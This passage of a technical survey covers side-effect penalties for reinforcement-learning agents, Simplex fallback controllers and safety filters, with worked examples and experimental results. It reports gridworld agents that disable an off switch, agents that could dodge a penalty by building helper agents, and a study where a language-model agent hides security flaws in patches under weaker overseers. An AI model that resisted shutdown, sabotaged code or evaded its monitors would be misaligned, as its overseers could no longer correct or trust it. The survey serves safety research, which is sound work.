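Another of their gridworlds shows the difference. A box stands between the agent and its goal. Pushing the box down is quicker but wedges it permanently in a corner. Pushing it right takes slightly longer, but the agent can push it back afterwards. Doing so leaves the agent on the other side of the box, so the agent cannot restore the exact starting state after either push. The table shows which of the four arrangements in a simplified version the agent can still reach, with γ = 1 and the start as the baseline.

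| Arrangement | From the start | After pushing right | After pushing into the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box in the passage, agent on the near side (start) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Box on the right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Box in the passage, agent on the far side | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Box in the corner | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Unreachability** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Relative reachability** | 0 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Suppose the longer route reduces the agent's reward by two points and the penalty applies once. Under unreachability, the agent takes the short route whatever λ is, because both pushes incur the same penalty. Under relative reachability, it pushes the box to the right if 0.25λ is more than 2, which means λ must be above 8.

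Turner and colleagues generalised the idea from reaching states to earning rewards. The designer supplies n auxiliary reward functions, and V_i(s) is the most reward of kind i that the agent could collect from state s:

d_AU = (1/n) Σ | V_i(baseline) − V_i(actual) |

Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), applies this to single actions. Write Q_i(s, a) for the reward of kind i that remains attainable after action a, and ∅ for doing nothing. The agent then receives

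task reward − λ × Σ | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) | / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

The division stops the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. These rewards can be random because, as Turner and colleagues explain, damage that blocks one goal tends to block many others, probably including the goal the designers should have specified. In one of their gridworlds, five random reward functions were enough.

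Relative reachability penalizes only losses, while AUP penalizes gains as well. If the hospital robot picks up a master key, it can reach more rooms than before, so AUP penalizes it and relative reachability does not. Penalizing gains helps when doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off. Avoiding shutdown then increases what the agent can attain, which a penalty on losses alone does not discourage. The drawback, as Krakovna and colleagues note, is that penalizing gains also hinders improvements that people would welcome. An agent might also still evade the penalty by building another agent to act for it.

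### Results in small gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of the three baselines and three measures, with and without discounting, except undiscounted attainable utility, which they left out because it did not converge reliably. They also varied whether relative reachability and attainable utility counted only losses or all changes. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 random seeds.

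| Baseline | Measure | Sushi (interference) | Vase (offsetting) | Box (size of damage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Starting state | Relative reachability | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Starting state | Attainable utility | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Inaction | Unreachability | Pass | Pass only without discounting | Fail |
| Inaction | Relative reachability | Pass | Pass only without discounting and counting only losses | Pass |
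| Inaction | Attainable utility | Pass | Fail; mixed when counting only losses | Pass |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Stepwise inaction | Attainable utility | Pass | Pass | Pass |

With the unreachability penalty and the starting-state baseline, the agent passes the sushi test by leaving the sushi alone, but this doesn't show that the penalty works. The agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always 1 and doesn't affect its choices. Undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline passes the vase test for a better reason. Moving the vase off the belt is reversible, so it incurs no penalty and the agent has nothing to offset.

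An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 on the sushi test and 0.98 on the vase test, but 0 on the box test. So the sushi and vase gridworlds mainly test for harm that the penalty introduces, and only the box gridworld tests for harm that it prevents. The tuning was also generous, as in the traffic simulator, because the researchers tried eight values of λ for each penalty and kept the one that did best on the designer's true objective.

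Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds, including one with a person to avoid and one with an off switch. Full AUP, with the stepwise baseline, absolute changes and rollouts, passed all five. They then altered the design one element at a time:

- With the starting-state baseline, the agent stopped a moving pallet it should have left alone, and it disabled the off switch.
- With the inaction baseline, it put the rescued vase back on the belt.
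- When only losses counted, it disabled the off switch.
- A version that learned without a model, and so had no rollouts, also disabled the off switch.

They ran relative reachability with the inaction baseline and counted only losses, and it failed the vase and off-switch tests. They expect it would pass all five tests with the stepwise baseline and absolute changes. If so, AUP did better in these tests mainly because of those two choices, rather than because it measures utility instead of reachability.

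### A larger simulated world

These gridworlds have a few dozen states. Exact relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states, which is infeasible in a world with billions of states, whereas AUP needs one learned value function for each auxiliary reward. SafeLife, a benchmark based on Conway's Game of Life, has billions of states. Cells on its large grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. Wainwright and Eckersley, who introduced the benchmark in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), thought both relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds.

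Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP there. The agent earned reward for building grey patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells. Its reward ignored the green cells, and the researchers measured side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. (That yardstick is itself an inaction baseline.) Training had three stages:

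1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps, and an encoder learned to compress what it saw into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward.
2. A network spent a million steps learning how much of that reward was attainable after each action.
3. The agent trained on the task with the AUP penalty for another 3.9 million steps, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

Two of the tasks used a slightly different schedule. The table compares the results with those of an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

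| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The researchers also trained an agent that was penalized for every cell that differed from its initial value, which is a starting-state baseline with a crude distance measure. On two of the three tasks without random cells, it caused fewer side effects than AUP, though it always earned less reward. On the task with random cells, it wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. This is expected from the sushi example, since the agent had not caused most of the changes it was penalized for.

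AUP was sensitive to its settings. When the final λ was well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards gave worse results than using one, the reverse of the gridworld findings, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. They tested the agents in their training environments, and the penalty compared each action with a single no-op, without rollouts. The results are good evidence that a stepwise penalty can reduce damage in a large simulated world with little loss of task performance, but much weaker evidence about delayed damage or unfamiliar surroundings.

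### Tests since 2025

Researchers still use the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), for example, combines it with a charge for harmful changes only. The largest recent test appears to be by Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, who applied a penalty modelled on AUP to language-model agents. Weaker models act as overseers and score each possible action. The penalty adds up how far those scores differ from the scores of a baseline action a₀:

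penalty(s, a) = Σ | q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀) |

In the main experiment, an agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues, and ten overseers scored every patch. When writing the highest-effort patch, the agent had a 50% chance of being told to hide a security flaw in it. The lowest-effort patch was the baseline. Always choosing the highest-effort patch solved 29.0% of the issues but deployed a flawed patch 55.0% of the time. Always choosing the baseline solved 12.0% and deployed no flawed patches. With the penalty, the system adjusted the penalty's weight during operation to keep the rate of flawed patches near 5%. It solved 14.3% of the issues and deployed a flawed patch 5.0% of the time.

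The gain over the baseline is small. None of the medium-effort patches had a flaw, so a rule that always chose them would have been safe, but the main comparison doesn't include that rule.

Overman and Bayati also tested the method on text adventure games with labels for unethical actions. In one game, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% at the loosest setting, with about the same reward as an unpenalised agent. The game has no "do nothing" option, so they used the action with the fewest violations as the baseline. This baseline is safe by definition, but choosing it requires the kind of label that impact penalties were meant to make unnecessary.

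Both experiments are far more realistic than gridworlds, but neither measured reachability or attainable utility, or used inaction rollouts. The evidence for those methods still comes from small simulated worlds and SafeLife.

Lindner and colleagues argue that going further is hard partly because many real environments are chaotic. Even rolling down a corridor changes the air currents and eventually the weather, so almost any action leads to a very different future from inaction. A high λ keeps the agent from moving, while a low one allows real damage along with the harmless changes. Coarser descriptions of the world help only partly, because chaos can affect them too. Overseers' scores are less affected because overseers can ignore the air currents, but the penalty is then only as reliable as their judgement.

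### When the agent should undo what it did

The early experiments treated offsetting as a fault, but *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2020) argues that it is sometimes what people want. For example, an agent going to the store must open the front door to leave the house. Unless it closes the door behind it, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the rollout predicts the wind. This penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door. Once the door is open, the default outcome is a broken vase, so leaving it open adds no further penalty. If the measure counts all changes, closing the door even incurs a second penalty, for saving the vase. The inaction baseline handles this case correctly because the vase would be intact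 if the agent had stayed at home, so the agent still has a reason to close the door after opening it.

An agent that opens a door to reach the store should undo the effects of opening it, because opening the door was only a way to get there. An agent whose task is to save a vase from a conveyor belt should not undo the rescue. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to undo either action, while the inaction baseline creates an incentive to undo both. The starting-state baseline handles both examples correctly but gives the agent an incentive to interfere with other people.

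Krakovna and colleagues recommend going back to the inaction baseline and build their future-tasks method on it. Side effects matter, they argue, because people may want the agent to do something else later in the same environment. The method picks a possible future task at random, such as reaching a certain state, and imagines two agents setting out to do it. One starts from the actual state and would need N steps. The other starts from the inaction baseline and would need M. The real agent receives a bonus proportional to

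γ^max(N, M)

Suppose γ is 0.95 and the task takes 5 steps from the baseline. If the agent's actions lengthen it to 8 steps, the factor falls from 0.77 to 0.66. If they shorten it to 3, the factor stays at 0.77, so the agent gains nothing by improving on the baseline. If the task is impossible from the baseline, as with any task that needs the eaten sushi, the bonus is zero whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in worlds without randomness, no policy collects more of this bonus than the baseline policy, and the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

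They compared it with a simpler bonus for being able to return to the starting state. The table gives the average number of interferences (sushi) or side effects (the other worlds) per episode. The vase here stands in the agent's path, and in the last two worlds the agent collects coins among boxes that can get stuck.

| Method | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
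| No bonus | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bonus for reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks without a baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with inaction baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with inaction baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes, and the neural-network version, which can handle larger worlds, still caused about a third of the damage there. The tuning was more realistic than in the earlier experiments because the researchers chose the largest bonus that still let the agent earn all its task reward (90% for the neural network), and a designer can observe task reward. But they did not include the stepwise baseline or a world like the one with the door, so their case for preferring the inaction baseline rests on the argument rather than these results.

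Randomness also complicates the choice of baseline. Suppose a person walks into the room one time in ten and knocks over a vase. The agent should not interfere with that person, and it should not break the vase itself the other nine times. The right baseline is what would have happened on that particular occasion if the agent had done nothing, and only a simulator can replay the same chance events to determine that.

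The inaction baseline still gives the agent an incentive to put the rescued vase back on the belt. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues propose rewarding the agent at every step while the task remains done. In the earlier example, the penalty for an intact vase was 2 points per step, so an agent that earns 3 points for each step with the vase off the belt, instead of 50 points once, does better by leaving the vase where it is. Krakovna and colleagues think relying on the reward is reasonable here because designers can more easily state what the task should achieve than list everything the agent should avoid.

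Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harmful side effects of the finished state. Second, many tasks have no finished state and give rewards along the way. Third, an agent that keeps receiving rewards after it has finished has a new reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that the field still needs a baseline that permits only desirable offsetting.

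Designers can also leave the reward unchanged and restart the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a reward. The rescued vase becomes part of the baseline as soon as the agent saves it. On the trip to the store, the agent gets no reward until it arrives, so it still has a reason to close the door. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real progress. Designers still need rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode; otherwise the agent avoids the penalty for delayed damage.

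In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) suggest limiting the comparison to a fixed window. The agent chooses a policy for the next several steps, and the penalty compares the result with that of doing nothing over the same steps. This gives the agent a reason to clean up after itself within the window, for example by closing a door it opened. The penalty doesn't count damage that appears after the window, so a longer window covers more of it. But a longer window also encourages the agent to reverse older changes that other people may have come to depend on.

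## Building a fallback controller and deciding when it takes over

A large reward can outweigh an impact penalty, but it can't stop a fallback controller from taking over. The drawback is that engineers have to work out which states the fallback controller can rescue the system from, and the decision module has to check many times a second that the system will stay within those states.

### Sha's original design

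Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture in a 2001 article, as Crenshaw recounts in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008).

Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly but cannot prove it of a much faster one. They can still use the fast program under these rules:

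1. It may reorder the items but not add, delete or change any.
2. A simple check goes through its output once to see whether the items are in order.
3. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead.

The combined program is always correct, even if the "fast program" is a person sorting by hand.

Control is harder because there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still stabilise the system after the command. The decision module rejects any command that might make that impossible and accepts all others, so a learned controller can still be slow, wasteful or clumsy under Simplex.

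Sha's in-service example is the Boeing 777, which has a new and complex normal flight controller and a secondary controller using control laws from the Boeing 747 that had already flown for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle. Hobbs and colleagues describe an even simpler fallback in the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, a preset roll and pull. The rescue of the student pilot in 2016 shows that this fallback can work in service, but one rescue isn't enough to estimate a failure rate. A safety case would also need the numbers of flight hours, unnecessary takeovers, and crashes that the system failed to prevent.

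The guarantee also depends on the computer running the safety software reliably. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the fallback controller and decision module must run correctly in every control cycle, so an operating-system crash that stops either one can make the system unsafe. Nesti and colleagues reduced this risk by running the learned controller and the safety software in separate virtual machines on one chip. In their first test system, a motor-driven arm that balances a pendulum upright, the monitor ran every 2 milliseconds and also checked whether the learned controller's output had arrived on time.

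### The switching condition

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines the recoverable region R as the largest set of safe states from which one step of the fallback controller leads to a state in R.

Let s be the current state, a the action that the learned controller proposes, and T the decision period, which is the time between checks. Write Reach(s, a, T) for every state the system could pass through during that period, allowing for disturbances. The decision module then applies this rule:

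allow a only if Reach(s, a, T) ⊆ R; otherwise use the fallback controller's action

The proof is by induction. The system starts in R. If the learned action passes the check, the system is still in R one period later. If the action fails, the fallback controller takes over from the current state, which is in R, and keeps the system there.

Engineers rarely know R exactly, so they use an estimate. If the estimate is too small, the fallback controller takes over more often than necessary. If it includes even one state that the fallback controller cannot recover from, the proof fails.

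Checking only that the current state is in R is not enough, because the next action could take the system too far outside it. Phan and colleagues list three ways to account for this. The decision module can compute the whole reachable set, or simulate a single step if the system has no randomness. It can also skip prediction and check the current state against a smaller region, which leaves a margin equal to the decision period times the fastest possible rate of change. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this last method as common.

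### A braking example

A car is travelling at 20 m/s on a dry road towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback controller brakes at 5 m/s², the decision period is 0.2 s, and the learned controller may accelerate at up to 2 m/s².

1. From speed v, the fallback controller needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop, which is 40 m at 20 m/s. The recoverable region contains every state in which the gap to the obstacle is larger than this stopping distance.
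2. In the worst case, the learned controller accelerates for the whole of the next period, and the car reaches 20 + 2 × 0.2 = 20.4 m/s.
3. During that period the car covers 20 × 0.2 + ½ × 2 × 0.2² = 4.04 m.
4. From 20.4 m/s, the fallback controller needs 20.4²/10 = 41.62 m to stop.
5. The total is 4.04 + 41.62 = 45.66 m.

The fallback controller must therefore take over when the gap falls to about 45.7 m. If the decision module finds a gap of 45.8 m, it can allow one more period of acceleration. After that period, the gap is 41.76 m, the fallback controller takes over, and the car stops 14 cm from the obstacle.

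A decision module that checked only the current state would wait until the gap was 40 m to brake. At 41 m it would let the car accelerate, and one period later the car would have 36.96 m left but need 41.62 m to stop. Even with full braking, it would hit the obstacle at 6.8 m/s.

The general formula, with a for the greatest acceleration and b for the fallback controller's braking, is

takeover gap = vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b)

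Checking less often is costly. With a decision period of 0.5 s, the fallback controller would have to take over at 54.4 m.

The margin method gives almost the same answer. The spare distance, which is the gap minus the stopping distance, shrinks fastest when the car is moving at 20.4 m/s and still accelerating. The gap then closes at 20.4 m/s while the stopping distance grows at 8.16 m/s, so the spare distance shrinks by at most (20.4 + 8.16) × 0.2 = 5.71 m in one period. Adding this to the 40 m stopping distance gives a takeover gap of 45.71 m. A decision module that checks the proposed action can wait longer when the action is mild. For example, if the learned controller proposes to hold its speed, the takeover gap is only 44 m.

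### Finding the recoverable region

The car's recoverable region comes from a school formula, but most systems need one of the methods below.

A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number that is zero at the target state, positive elsewhere, and always falling while the fallback controller acts. V behaves like the energy of a marble rolling in a bowl, which friction reduces, so the marble never climbs higher than where it was released. Because V keeps falling, a system that starts with V below some level c stays below c. If all states with V below c are safe, they form a recoverable region.

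For a linear system dx/dt = Ax, where A includes the fallback controller, engineers can use V(x) = xᵀPx. They choose a positive-definite matrix Q, for instance the identity, and solve AᵀP + PA = −Q for P. The region is an ellipsoid. Checking whether a state lies inside requires a few multiplications, which took less than half a microsecond on Nesti and colleagues' pendulum. But an ellipsoid often fits the true region badly, so the fallback controller takes over too soon. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues find the region with a barrier certificate, a related kind of function whose boundary separates the states the fallback controller can reach from the unsafe ones.

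Nesti and colleagues tested their ellipsoid by simulating the pendulum from points on its boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%. The fallback controller recovered the pendulum from every state they tested, though they note that sampling can't guarantee this for all states. Their monitor checked only the current state and didn't predict future ones. This never caused a failure in their experiments, probably because the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true region, but they say that a proper design should include the prediction.

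Reachability analysis follows a set of starting states at once. Engineers divide the state space into cells. For each cell, they compute an envelope containing every path the system could take from it under the fallback controller. They accept the cell if the envelope stays safe and ends inside a small region they have already proved stable. Otherwise they split the cell and try again. The envelope is always somewhat too large, and the excess grows over time, so the method may reject good cells, but it never accepts a bad one if the model is correct.

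The calculation is usually too slow to run while the system operates. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) needed about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of a delivery robot's fallback controller, even though they described the robot by just two numbers, its distance from the path and its heading error. They calculated the regions in advance and stored separate ones for different path curvatures. During operation, the decision module only has to look up the regions that match the next stretch of path and find the states common to all of them.

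Simulating the fallback controller is the easiest method and gives the weakest evidence. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* did this for an earlier delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. It simulated 100 random paths from each of 11,907 starting states, or 1,190,700 runs. From the states accepted as recoverable, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 m from the path. In a later test, however, it strayed 0.936 m on a square track whose sharp turns were harder than anything in the random paths. It stayed within the 1 m limit only because the limit left a margin above the largest deviation in the earlier simulations.

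### Handing control back

According to Phan and colleagues, the fallback controller in the traditional design stays in charge permanently once it takes over. That may suit an emergency landing, but a delivery robot has to return to its main controller to finish its round. If it returns too early, the two controllers can alternate rapidly, which may make the system unstable even if each controller is stable alone.

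The earlier delivery robot waited a fixed 12.45 seconds, the longest time the fallback controller had needed in simulation to bring it back to the path. A fixed wait is simple, but it keeps the robot in its slow mode long after most problems are over. Other designs use a second, smaller region. On the pendulum, the fallback controller takes over when xᵀPx reaches 1 and hands back control when it falls below 0.1. Jäger and colleagues also hand back control inside a small stable region, and in simulation the exact boundary made no consistent difference.

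Phan and colleagues sometimes simulate the learned controller for a number of steps instead, and return control only if it would not trigger another takeover in that time. They argue that the choice of rule for returning control doesn't affect safety, because the switching condition applies again as soon as the learned controller is back. Engineers can therefore choose a rule that keeps operation smooth. After some takeovers, it may be best to let a person decide. When Nesti and colleagues' rover makes an emergency stop, an operator has to acknowledge it before the learned controller can drive again.

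### Altering an action instead of replacing it

A Simplex system replaces a rejected action entirely. A safety filter changes it only as much as necessary. If u is the acceleration the filter sends to the car and u_learned the one that the learned controller proposed, the filter solves this problem in every period:

minimise (u − u_learned)² subject to h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(current state)

Here h is a control barrier function, which measures how far the system is from danger. In the braking example, h can be the spare distance. The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, sets the largest fraction of that distance the car may use up in one period. If γ is 0.1, the car may use up to a tenth of it.

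The table shows what happens when the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the learned controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². Negative numbers mean braking.

| Gap | Simplex switch | Filter, γ = 1 | Filter, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| 80 m | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| 60 m | +2 | +2 | −2.5 |
| 45 m | −5 | +1.2 | −4.4 |
| 40 m | −5 | −5 | −5 |

With γ = 1, the filter interferes least, but it hardly helps. At 45 m it lets the car accelerate slightly, which uses up all the spare distance, so the car must brake fully in the next period. With γ = 0.1, the car slows smoothly, but the filter starts to interfere at more than 80 m. A switch leaves the learned controller unrestricted for longer and then brakes hard.

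A shield is a similar device, often used in systems with a fixed list of actions. It either removes the actions that fail the safety check before the learned policy chooses, or replaces the policy's choice with a safe action if that choice fails the check.

Jäger and colleagues give several reasons for preferring a switch to a filter on a small robot. The filter's problem is easy to solve if the control input enters the equations of motion linearly, but for other systems engineers may be unable to guarantee that the computer finds an answer before the period ends. The problem may also have no solution, for example if the brakes are too weak to satisfy the constraint. Near the boundary, small fluctuations can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly, which wears out motors. In a Simplex system, the fallback controller always has an action ready.

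Designers can also blend the two controllers' commands and give the fallback controller more weight as danger approaches. This makes the motion smoother, but the average of two safe commands may be unsafe. If one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, averaging their commands can send the vehicle straight into it.

### Retraining the learned controller and dropping the verified one

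The Neural Simplex architecture of Phan and colleagues uses takeovers to improve the learned controller. While the fallback controller drives, the learned one keeps proposing actions, but the system doesn't carry them out. A simulator predicts where each action would have led, and the training algorithm penalises any that would have taken the system out of the recoverable region. On a simulated inverted pendulum, controllers trained with such a penalty proposed no unrecoverable actions from 1,000 random starting states.

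In Black-Box Simplex, the design by Mehmood and colleagues with an unverified fallback controller, each period works like this:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The fallback controller writes a plan that begins with that action and then brings the system to safety.
3. The decision module checks the plan against a model of the system. The plan passes if the system stays safe throughout and remains safe if it repeats the last command forever.
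4. If the plan passes, the decision module stores it and carries out its first action.
5. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the decision module carries out the next action of the plan it already has.

In the braking example, a plan might be "accelerate for 0.2 s, then brake at 5 m/s² until the car stops, then stay still". This plan passes with a gap of 45.8 m but fails with 45 m, in which case the car follows its stored plan and brakes.

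The system always has a checked plan, so it stays safe even if both controllers produce nonsense. This requires a safe plan at the start, an accurate model and a manoeuvre that can continue indefinitely, which is harder to find for an aeroplane than for a car. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of aircraft could fly in circles that never cross. In their simulation, neural networks flew 15 F-16s from points around a circle to the opposite side. Two aircraft collided without the decision module, but with it all 15 stayed at least 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern that looked like a roundabout.

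### Two generations of delivery robot

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* tested its 2025 robot in simulation with two learned controllers, one fully trained and one deliberately undertrained. The fallback controller steers towards a point on the path ahead and drives at no more than 0.5 m/s. The table gives the results of 30 runs per controller on the square track.

| Controller | Largest distance from the path | Average speed |
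|---|---|---|
| Fully trained, alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Training cut short, alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Fully trained, with fallback | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Training cut short, with fallback | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
| Fallback controller alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |

Both learned controllers broke the 1 m limit on their own but stayed within it when backed by the fallback controller. On this track, though, the combined system was hardly faster than the fallback controller alone, and it strayed farther from the path. On a smoother, curved track, the combination with the fully trained controller was about 9% faster than the fallback controller. An evaluation of a Simplex system should include the fallback controller's own results, because a comparison with the unprotected learned controller doesn't show how much the learned controller adds.

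In 2026, Jäger and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier robot, tried to recover some of the lost performance. They used two fallback controllers, a slower one with a larger recoverable region and a faster one that usually recovers sooner. The learned controller may continue as long as either could rescue the robot. In simulation, this gave the learned controller slightly more freedom, letting the robot drift 0.44 m from the path on average before a takeover, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m with each fallback controller alone.

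Their most useful result concerns the look-ahead. They first simulated the robot with the equations they had used to compute the recoverable region, reversed its steering for three seconds, and predicted one control period (0.05 s) ahead. The robot stayed within 1 m of its path in all 4,000 runs. They then injected the same kind of fault on the real robot, on circular tracks of three curvatures. The table totals the results across all tracks and fallback controllers.

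| Look-ahead | Largest distance from the path | Takeovers | Violations of the 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 0.5 s | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

The proof was correct for the equations, but the equations ignored wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. A longer look-ahead compensates by triggering the fallback earlier. However, Jäger and colleagues chose its length by testing, so the evidence for the real robot is 70 takeovers without a violation rather than a proof. They plan to include the missing physics in the calculation.

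They also drove the robot on an urban test track with a neural network that imitated a human driver, using a look-ahead of 0.6 s. In three runs, the fallback controllers took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 s, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path. Across 81,749 decisions in the circular tests, the decision module took 0.028 ms on average and at most 4.13 ms of the 50 ms period.

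Engineers can build a monitor without a computed region, as Nesti and colleagues did for a rover. A laser scanner measures the distance ahead and to both sides. As obstacles get closer, the monitor limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then orders a stop. The researchers set the distance for each step by experiment because the corridor floor was slippery. The rover stopped in time when it drove at a wall at its top speed of about 3 m/s. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds. These tests cover one rover on one floor, so the limits would need new tests for a different rover or floor.

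### When the learned component is the eyes

All the designs so far rely on the decision module having correct measurements. If a neural network that detects obstacles misses a parked car, the decision module treats the road as empty and never switches to the fallback controller.

Perception Simplex addresses this with a separate, conventional obstacle detector that uses a laser scanner, as Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Synergistic Simplex*. Its designers proved that it finds any obstacle whose height y and distance x satisfy y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the scanner and the algorithm. The detector is therefore guaranteed to find taller obstacles from farther away, and the guaranteed range sets the highest safe speed. In the braking example, a guaranteed range of 45.7 m allows the car to drive at 20 m/s, while a range of 30 m limits it to just under 16 m/s.

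The detector finds obstacles but doesn't identify their lane, so the car may stop for a vehicle parked in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex lets the safety software use the lane markings the neural network detects to decide how hard to react. The software brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane and only releases the accelerator for those in the next one. It can also send the obstacle's position to the learned planner, which can then try to find a safe route before the software brakes.

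Bansal and colleagues tested the use of lane markings in CARLA, a driving simulator, with clear weather, no traffic and a parked obstacle that the neural network always failed to detect. Each system drove ten times in each situation.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | Hit it every time | Finished every run, in 10.5 s on average |
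| Perception Simplex | Never hit it | Finished 10% of runs |
| Synergistic Simplex | Never hit it | Finished 70% of runs, in 15.1 s on average |

With either safety system, the car never finished a run with an obstacle in its lane, because each test ended when the car stopped. In a second simulator, where the planner could change the car's route, the car finished 29 of 39 such runs.

Safety standards normally forbid safety software from relying on a neural network. Bansal and colleagues argue that using one to detect lane markings is an acceptable exception because a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway. They prove that the original guarantee, which covers only missed obstacles, still holds if lane detection is independent of obstacle detection. They rule out using any output that obstacle detection depends on, since one fault could then disable both the network and its safeguard.

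However, their definition of independence is weak, requiring only that neither function uses the other's output. In their test, both outputs came from the same neural network, so fog or an unusual road surface could plausibly affect both. If both fail, the new design is riskier than Perception Simplex under their formula. Suppose a lane fault causes an accident 10% of the time, a missed obstacle causes one 50% of the time without a safeguard, and a lane fault misleads the safeguard 20% of the time. With both faults present, the accident risk is 55% for the network alone, 10% for Perception Simplex and 19% for Synergistic Simplex. The guarantee also assumes working sensors and obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

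### Routing between language models

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes a Simplex layer for cars, drones and robots that use large pretrained models. The language model helps interpret the scene and suggest plans, while a monitor and a verified controller protect the physical system. Some of the thresholds at which the monitor intervenes come from testing, and the paper stresses that these don't provide formal guarantees.

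A chat service could copy the pattern by having a classifier send risky requests to a more cautious language model, but it would lack most of the Simplex guarantee. Engineers have no equations that predict what a reader will do with an answer, so they can't compute the reachable states or a recoverable region. Nobody has verified the cautious model or the classifier, both of which are learned. The developers could claim at most a measured error rate on the kinds of request they tested.

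Sha's sorting program is a better example for language models. If a language model writes a formal proof, a small verified program can check every step and reject the proof if any step fails. This works because the program can fully check the output before anyone uses it, which is rarely possible for advice, conversation or most agent tasks.

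## Choosing the distance measure and how strictly to enforce it

A fallback controller either takes over or leaves the learned policy in control. A penalty is graded, so it can be too weak or too strong, and it can also measure the wrong thing. Its designer has to choose what to compare and how to measure the difference before deciding how much difference to allow.

### Similar actions, different states

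The usual KL penalty compares what two policies would do in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues show how this comparison can fail in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The base policy imitates a standard insulin controller. The true reward measures the patient's health risk, while the proxy reward puts more weight on the cost of insulin. Training on the proxy produced a policy that tended to give only slightly less insulin than the base policy, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

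In a simplified example, a patient starts in the healthy range, and at each step the base policy has a 1% chance of giving a dose that permanently pushes the patient out of it. A new policy has a 2% chance. While the patient is healthy, the two policies are only 0.004 nats apart per step, but if each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, the weighted share of time the patient spends in the healthy range falls from 50% under the base policy to 34% under the new one.

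Finer time steps make the problem worse. With per-step chances of 0.1% and 0.2% and a discount factor of 0.999, the gap per step shrinks to 0.0004 nats, but the healthy share still falls from 50% to 33%. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any divergence averaged over the two policies' actions, and however steeply the penalty rises with it, there is an environment in which a policy improves its penalised score while earning less true reward than the base policy.

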